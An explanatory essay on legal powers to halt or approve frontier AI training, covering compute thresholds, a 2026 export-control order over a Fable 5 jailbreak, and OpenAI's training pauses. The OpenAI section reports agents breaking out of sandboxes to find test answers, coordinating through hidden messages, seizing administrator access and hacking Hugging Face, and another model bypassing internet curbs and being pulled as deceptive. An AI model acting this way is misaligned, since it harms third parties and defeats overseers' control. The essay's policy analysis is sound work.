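# Who may halt or approve frontier AI training: legal powers set in advance

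## Training runs, stop orders and prior approval

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Such models write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer, and building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies build them through training runs, which are computations that set a model's internal numbers, called weights, using very large amounts of data. Legislatures have so far focused mostly on what happens after training. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared frontier AI laws and bills of 2025 in the European Union and the United States, and found that duties apply mainly when a developer releases a model to outsiders.

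The question of who may halt a training run, or must approve it beforehand, became more pressing in 2026. In June the US Commerce Department used export-control law to cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the country has no coherent legal framework for this power. By the autumn, policymakers were proposing to require means of rapidly interrupting an AI system, and some proposals would let officials order their use, according to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026). Klaassen and Frazier (2026) objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that nobody had made clear who would give the order, what it would switch off, or on what grounds. These kill switches interrupt a system that is already running, whereas a power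 over training applies earlier, while the developer is still making the model.

### The stages of a training run

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. In the largest stage, pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the model handles such material well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad but unrefined abilities.

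Post-training refines the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples chosen for a purpose. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They may then use it inside the company, release it to customers, or do one long before the other.

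| Stage | What an outsider could observe | What an official could stop or require |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: the developer reserves chips and estimates the computation | Chip purchases and data-centre construction; the plan itself only if the developer must report it | Permission before the run starts |
| Pre-training | That a large computing site is busy; what it is computing only with access to records or hardware | The computation, and any copying of saved weights |
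| Post-training | Very little from outside the company | Further training of the base model |
| Testing | Results that the developer shares, or tests that outsiders run with its permission | The step from testing to use |
| Internal use | What the company or its staff disclose | Staff access, and the permissions that the model holds |
| Release | User reports, independent research, press coverage | Sale and online access, though not copies that others have downloaded |

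The boundaries are less firm than a table makes them look, because developers keep training models after release and run stages in parallel. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). It treats a model's life as beginning when the large pre-training run starts, and counts everything the same developer does to it afterwards as work on the same model.

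Researchers have proposed ways to make pre-training more visible. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which software built into the chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights for an inspector to retrieve, developers keep records that prove which run produced the snapshot, and governments track chip sales so that nobody can assemble a large hidden stock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds a check in which data-centre operators account for their chip-hours and a second data centre that all sides trust repeats part of the declared work to confirm that it took place. Both schemes need the operator's cooperation or special hardware, and neither lets an official see what a run is doing from outside the building.

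Internal use is even harder to track. A product on the market draws complaints, reviews and tests by competitors, but a model used only by employees does not. Kwon and Casper note that companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, which can include launching new training runs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the company's model Claude as actively helping to design its successor. An order that halts one run but not internal use may therefore leave much of the developer's progress towards the next model unaffected.

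### Stopping training and withdrawing a model

When a training run is halted, the developer pays for idle chips and loses time against its competitors, and future users wait longer for the model. Unlike withdrawing a released model, halting a run doesn't take away something people already rely on.

An official who wants to halt a training run has less evidence than one who acts after it ends. The model may not yet have the ability that causes concern, and the only measurements are usually the developer's own. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. It calls the resulting difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, as they nearly always do when they stop a training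 run, may impose measures that do no good or some harm, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed in the meantime.

A training run is also easier to conceal than a product. Anyone can check whether a chatbot is still on sale, but an inspector needs access to a data center's records or machines to learn whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Developers can now spread some training across several sites. They also save copies of the weights during a run so that a fault does not destroy weeks of work, and they can use such a copy to resume a halted run months later or in another country. A temporary halt therefore loses little work, but an order that covers only the computation does not stop a developer from moving the partly trained model elsewhere.

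Once a developer publishes a model's weights for download, nobody can recall them, so an order can be fully effective only if an official issues it before publication. The official could forbid release without restricting training.

An order to stop training may be hard to enforce even when the government has the power to issue it. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that someone other than the developer may have technical control over a chip, a data centre or a network connection. Some developers rent their computing power, so an order might have to bind a cloud company as well. Cutting the electricity is a poor substitute. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut the power both swiftly and lawfully if an AI system had escaped its operator's control. They also found that on-site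 backup power had kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. A training run with a known owner and address would be easier to stop than an escaped system, but in practice stopping it would still depend on the company obeying.

### Compute thresholds

A law on frontier training has to identify the runs it covers, preferably before anyone knows what the model can do. Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which the law applies, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Heim and Koessler observed in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators increasingly relied on these thresholds, with little scholarship to guide them.

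Two compute thresholds recur in laws and proposals on frontier AI training. Above 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), the EU's AI Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and may argue that the presumption is wrong in its case. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. The higher threshold, 10^26, comes from a US executive order, since revoked, that imposed reporting duties. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, uses the same threshold. It would count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total and let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation.

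For a standard language model, a simple formula gives the computation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters (in effect, weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model processes a token and roughly four more when the training procedure calculates how to correct the model.

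DeepSeek V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, makes a good test. DeepSeek gives its size as 1.6 trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are active for any one token. In a model of this type, a mixture of experts, each token passes through a few specialised parts of the network, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates training computation for many published models, accordingly counts only the active parameters. The news site The Decoder puts the training text at 33 trillion tokens. So:

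6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

The estimate is about a tenth of 10^26 and 3% short of 10^25. It covers only pre-training, while the EU count also includes fine-tuning and generating private synthetic training data, so a modest amount of either would put the model over the EU threshold. The choice of parameter count matters far more. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the formula would give about 3.2 × 10^26, which is above both thresholds. The European Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%, a margin wide enough to put this model on either side of 10^25.

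A second method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. For example, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, would pass 10^25 operations in a little over two days and 10^26 in about 23. A developer could therefore pass 10^25 well before a two-week notification deadline. The Commission expects developers to make their estimate before the large run begins, but a developer that has to notify it need not wait for an answer.

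Outsiders can seldom estimate a model's training compute with confidence, because developers publish less and less. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations. The largest was xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26. For many of the others, Epoch had to infer the compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It projects tens or hundreds of models above 10^26 by 2030, so a threshold that covers only frontier models today will cover a much larger group within a few years unless it is revised.

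The deeper objection is that training computation is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning and the computation spent while a model is in use have both become more important relative to pre-training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the computation of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). And under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one need not count the larger model's training. Ansari still regards thresholds as a useful first screen. That seems right, and it suggests that a threshold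 can settle which developers must report or apply for permission, but is weak ground for ordering a particular run to stop, since crossing it gives no specific evidence that the run is dangerous.

### The legal vocabulary

A *statute* is a law that a legislature passes, such as a state's food-safety act. An *agency* is a public body that carries out statutes, such as a health department that inspects restaurant kitchens. *Delegated power* is authority that the legislature gives to an agency. For example, the food-safety act might let the health department set the maximum temperature for restaurant refrigerators.

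A *stop order* is a binding instruction to suspend or restrict an activity that was lawful until then, as when an inspector finds rats in a restaurant and closes the kitchen. *Prior approval* is a requirement to get permission before starting, as when a restaurant needs a licence before it may serve wine. If officials are slow to act, an activity that needs prior approval has to wait, while one subject only to stop orders continues.

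The *default*, or what happens in law if the authority does not decide in time, is therefore important. If the licensing board has not answered within sixty days, the owner's application might count as granted or as refused. Stop orders can also have defaults. For instance, a closure might lapse after ten days unless the department renews it.

In *judicial review*, a court examines whether an official acted lawfully. The owner of the closed restaurant, for example, can ask a judge whether the inspector had the power to close it and followed the required steps. An *exclusivity clause* makes one procedure the only lawful way for any official to take a given action. If only the health department may close a kitchen over hygiene, the mayor cannot order the police to do it. *Preemption* is a related rule under which federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

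### Seven questions

A legislature can set a rule before any dispute arises (an ex ante rule) for who may stop or approve training, and by what procedure. It can also leave the matter open, so that officials who want to intervene must rely on their existing general powers. The officials, the company and the courts then settle who had authority, and on what basis, after a dispute has arisen. Lawyers call this ad hoc resolution. A statute can also combine the two approaches, for example by naming the official but leaving the grounds to that official's judgment. Under any of these arrangements, someone must eventually answer seven questions.

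1. **Who decides?** The candidates include a cabinet secretary, a specialist agency, a judge and the president.
2. **Which act does the power reach?** It may cover starting a run, continuing one, later training, internal use or release. An order against release alone leaves the training run going.
3. **What is the trigger?** This is the fact or finding that must exist before the authority may act: a compute threshold, a failed test, an incident, or an official's belief that danger is near.
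4. **How fast does it run?** The time to reach a decision counts, and so does the time to carry it out. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for attending to who should decide and neglecting how the stop would happen.
5. **What is the default?** If the authority stays silent, either the developer may proceed or it may not, and an emergency order either lapses or stays in force.
6. **Who reviews the decision?** A court may examine an order before it takes effect or only afterwards, and may defer heavily to the official's technical judgment or hardly at all.
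7. **Are other officials shut out?** Without an exclusivity clause or preemption, a company that satisfies one authority may still face an order from another, under a different statute and on different grounds.

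## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A June 2026 Commerce Department order made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models from the market three days after their launch. No statute gives the department power over AI models as such. Export-control law governs what goods and know-how American firms may send abroad, and officials had previously applied it to AI almost entirely by restricting chips. The order concerned access to finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones, but its legal theory could extend to some of the people who carry out training.

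### From objection to order

In early April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems before others gained the same ability. When Anthropic proposed admitting about 70 more, for a total of roughly 120, the White House told the company it opposed the plan. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to worries about security and computing capacity.

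On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), after cancelling an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation. The order directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under section 3(c), nothing in the framework authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form, but the administration's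 first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

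At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no licence, so in practice foreign nationals were banned from using the models until Commerce granted one or withdrew the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and within hours it had switched both models off for everyone.

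Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June with a second letter. For Mythos 5 only, it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

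The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that it does something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one for Fable 5. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein presents it alongside Anthropic's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic gave its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and, after two weeks of review with the government and Amazon, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

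| Point in dispute | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak produced | Help amounting to a working cyber weapon, according to Sacks | A few minor software flaws, and code showing how to exploit one of them |
| Whether other models could do the same | Lutnick's letter singled out Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes: weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested produced the exploit code |
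| What happened before the letter | Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused | Anthropic disputes that officials sought a pause, and says that it received only verbal evidence |
| The danger | Use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern | A "misunderstanding" about a narrow technique that had led to no known harm |

Anthropic's account changed slightly between its two statements. On 12 June it mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it first mentioned the exploit code on 30 June. Its comparison with other models is still a strong point. One of the eight models compared was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so on this task the order denied Chinese intelligence little that it could not get from a domestic model.

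However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and covered only one technique, so they do not fully address the government's broader worry. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. It also thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which would unlock a wide range of such abilities at once. An official who learned of a gap in the safeguards could reasonably fear a larger one.

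The letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the concern, which is harder to defend. The company later trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The failure of the old safeguards had prompted the order.

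### The export-control theory

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS ordinarily adds a restriction by changing these published rules, which can take months. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers. It treats the letter as an existing tool but calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

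Lutnick cited two grounds. The first is a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used this provision before, according to an export-control expert whom Reuters consulted. The second is a regulation under which BIS may require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the second choice odd. The regulation concerns a defined set of countries, whereas the order covered all foreign citizens except lawful US residents.

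Both grounds also require an export, which ordinarily means sending an item out of the country. Under the *deemed-export rule*, a firm that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has also legally exported it to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer in Ohio hands a restricted design to a Canadian colleague, the firm has exported it to Canada. The argument over the June order is mostly about whether typing a question into Fable 5 and reading the reply counts as receiving the technology.

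Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible on its face and distinguished three things that Commerce might be trying to control. The first is the model's weights, which are the clearest case because they are the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. The second is the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. The third is any access to the running model, and he doubted that the law reaches that far. Commerce could reply that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many of another model's answers.

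Lawyers who found the theory strained pointed to the department's past positions. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as not an export when no code or technology was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions are still on the BIS website. The Harvard essay adds that BIS decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Distillation is a similar reconstruction, so it is hard to see why the rule should treat it differently. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

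The theory is therefore strongest for people who handle the weights and weakest for customers who send prompts. Yet Anthropic had to shut the models down worldwide because of the ban on foreign customers.

### What the theory could do to a training run

Commerce could not use the legal theory behind the June order to halt a training run in an American data centre staffed only by citizens and permanent residents, because such a run involves no export.

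An "is informed" letter could restrict who works on a training run. Leading AI companies depend heavily on researchers from abroad, and an engineer who handles a half-trained model's weights has much closer access to the technology than any customer. The Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release. A letter about a model still in training could therefore require a licence for each foreign national with access to its weights. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, the June letter might already require licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure. The delay to each team would range from slight to severe, depending on who could take over the work.

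Commerce would have a firmer basis for stopping a developer from moving a run overseas. Sending saved weights to a data centre in another country is an export in the ordinary sense, so a letter could stop the developer from resuming a halted run there.

The trigger would be harder to meet, because BIS would have to find an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence for a model whose abilities nobody had yet measured. Section 3(c) of the June executive order mentions development but would give the developer little protection. It provides only that the framework creates no licensing requirement, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing statutory powers. This is also why Lutnick could send his letter ten days after the president had disclaimed mandatory licensing.

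### Consultation, Congress and a lawsuit

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement. The order, which shut everyone out, was therefore reviewed by fewer departments than a request to readmit one foreign customer would have been.

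When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that work belonged to CAISI, another part of Commerce. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House beforehand, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call."

Within two days of the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent him twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies, and whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked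 whether unrestricted models had the same capability, who would decide when access could resume, and by what criteria. A rule set in advance would have answered several of these questions before the dispute began.

At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies rather than fund more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

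The only widely noticed court challenge to the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside, in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act and that the model's outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some sanctions. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The court therefore did not rule on whether remote access is an export, and Commerce can argue again that it is.

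### Requests, a framework and an accord

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned an open launch, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, whereas Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of about 20 companies. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the request followed concerns at two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy. The administration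 cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline and briefed companies on it three days later, but did not publish the text. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that a company not briefed might have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms. The framework was still confidential on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the developers had to release a review's results or even disclose that it had taken place. By then, OpenAI had submitted its next model, Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive".

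On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control, under which a company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole arrangement. The accord covers both training and deployment. But it creates no legal duties, carries no penalties and, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes, does not require companies to publish the audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary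 "accord" on AI standards*. The company would still decide whether to stop a training run if an auditor found something alarming halfway through.

### The charge of de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps amount to a licensing regime that Congress never authorised. It said the president now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. It accepted that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and objected mainly to secret, unchecked control that a president could use to reward allies and punish critics.

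Kessler's testimony is the best support for this argument. When a member of Congress asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway. That warning makes it hard for a company to decline. OpenAI agreed to a limited preview two weeks after the Anthropic order, which is consistent with this argument, but it had been briefing the government for about a month and might have agreed anyway.

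Commerce also appears to have set conditions for lifting the order. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarised, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to a list of measures, including proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Anthropic's own commitments included earlier access for government testers, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and a significant allocation of computing power for government testing and research. The company described these as partly a continuation of existing work. Even so, a regulator might attach much the same conditions to a licence, and Commerce and Anthropic settled them in private while the models were under an export ban.

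The suspicion of favouritism is harder to assess. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal judge, Rita Lin, had temporarily blocked the label, as Fortune (2026) reported. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The White House then held back a model from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which counts against the whole policy being a vendetta. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties, even though OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with the earlier Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws.

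In the administration's defence, it had a report of a jailbreak in a model already on public sale, and no statute designed for such a case. Sacks presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort. The order took effect within hours, and the department withdrew it in under three weeks, once Anthropic had improved its filter. A new law would have come too late, and a slower procedure might have left a serious flaw open to attackers.

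That is a good argument for having an emergency power, and for using it before all the evidence is in. It does not explain why the order had to cover every foreign national instead of only users in the countries of concern, or why Commerce could not give Anthropic detailed reasons afterwards. Lutnick could reverse the order if he chose to, but the letter set no criteria for restoring access, and Anthropic had no assurance of when the restriction would end. A statute could allow equally fast action while requiring written reasons, an expiry date and prompt court review. Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe deployments and has proposed a draft bill.

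"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the launch of GPT-5.6, which waited for the government's consent. It fits later releases less certainly, because the framework is secret and outsiders cannot tell what happens to a developer that declines to take part. The term also implies more protection than the arrangement provides, since a licence normally gives its holder some protection as long as the holder keeps to the terms. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and, according to a person who spoke to Reuters, had its approval to release the model. Three days later Commerce stopped it under a different law, and nothing in the executive order prevented that. The exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act is meant to close this gap.

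## OpenAI's 2026 training pauses: companies stopping themselves

In the months after the June order against Anthropic, OpenAI twice paused training of its models without a government order. It announced the first pause in August, after its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. The second followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training got around its internet restrictions. Both times OpenAI itself decided what to stop and when to restart.

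### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws by itself. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work in groups, and never meant to release it. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards included in customers' versions.

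The models worked as agents, using a computer step by step to complete a task. Each ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents broke out to look for the test's solutions, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code.

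In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training runs, left messages for one another in an internal software store and used it to reach the internet | Around 26 May, one OpenAI team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff traced the scan to the test and advised that they need not stop it |
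| 4–7 July | Overloaded the software store until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, rebuilt the store and resumed cyber tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–21 July | Took control of more OpenAI systems | An alert led OpenAI to connect its models to the break-in; it told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

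The trouble began in training, weeks before the break-in. Staff had two good opportunities to stop the tests, on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or its significance, but admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and all training of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

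No American official had a power designed for this situation. Officials could have used the export-control theory behind the June order only to restrict foreign employees' access to the models. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, which could investigate a crime but had no special authority over OpenAI's research. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had secured safety commitments from OpenAI, but these left the power to halt a model with a committee of the company's board. Within days, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and other bills to create emergency powers.

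An official with such a power could have prevented the break-in only if OpenAI had reported the warning signs from May, June or early July. The break-in ended three days before Hugging Face disclosed it and eight days before OpenAI told the public about its models' role in it.

### The August pause

OpenAI disclosed its first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to a finding on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI describes a model at that level as able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

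OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer, and kept many other Astra jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems. It did not mention stopping pre-training.

OpenAI did not say who made the decision. Its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions, so on paper they stand unless the committee intervenes.

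During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. The group objects that OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but had not done so. The company had set a trigger in advance but was still working out what safeguards would be enough to continue.

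### The September pause

On 20 September, a model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the model found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot correctly answered a test question about the capital of France, the model sent 18 more. Most contained clues from its task, and in the rest it asked for ways to reach the wider internet.

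OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run did not stop automatically as expected. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI admitted to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said that staff who received its most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. If that rule applied here, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

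OpenAI first stopped the affected run and said it would never resume training that model. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Again, it did not say who made the decision. Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out further attacks on its own systems to look for other gaps. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met these conditions.

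OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and now trains frontier models without access to the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's own testing agents found more ways out of the isolated environments, and the company says it has fixed those gaps.

About a week after announcing this pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond its instructions. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. OpenAI could therefore continue developing the model even though it had withheld this version from customers.

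### Control Room, safety cases and stage reviews

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether that number is still authorised before producing output. Once someone orders a stop, the system refuses further requests from the job within 35 seconds. It also refuses all requests if Control Room fails.

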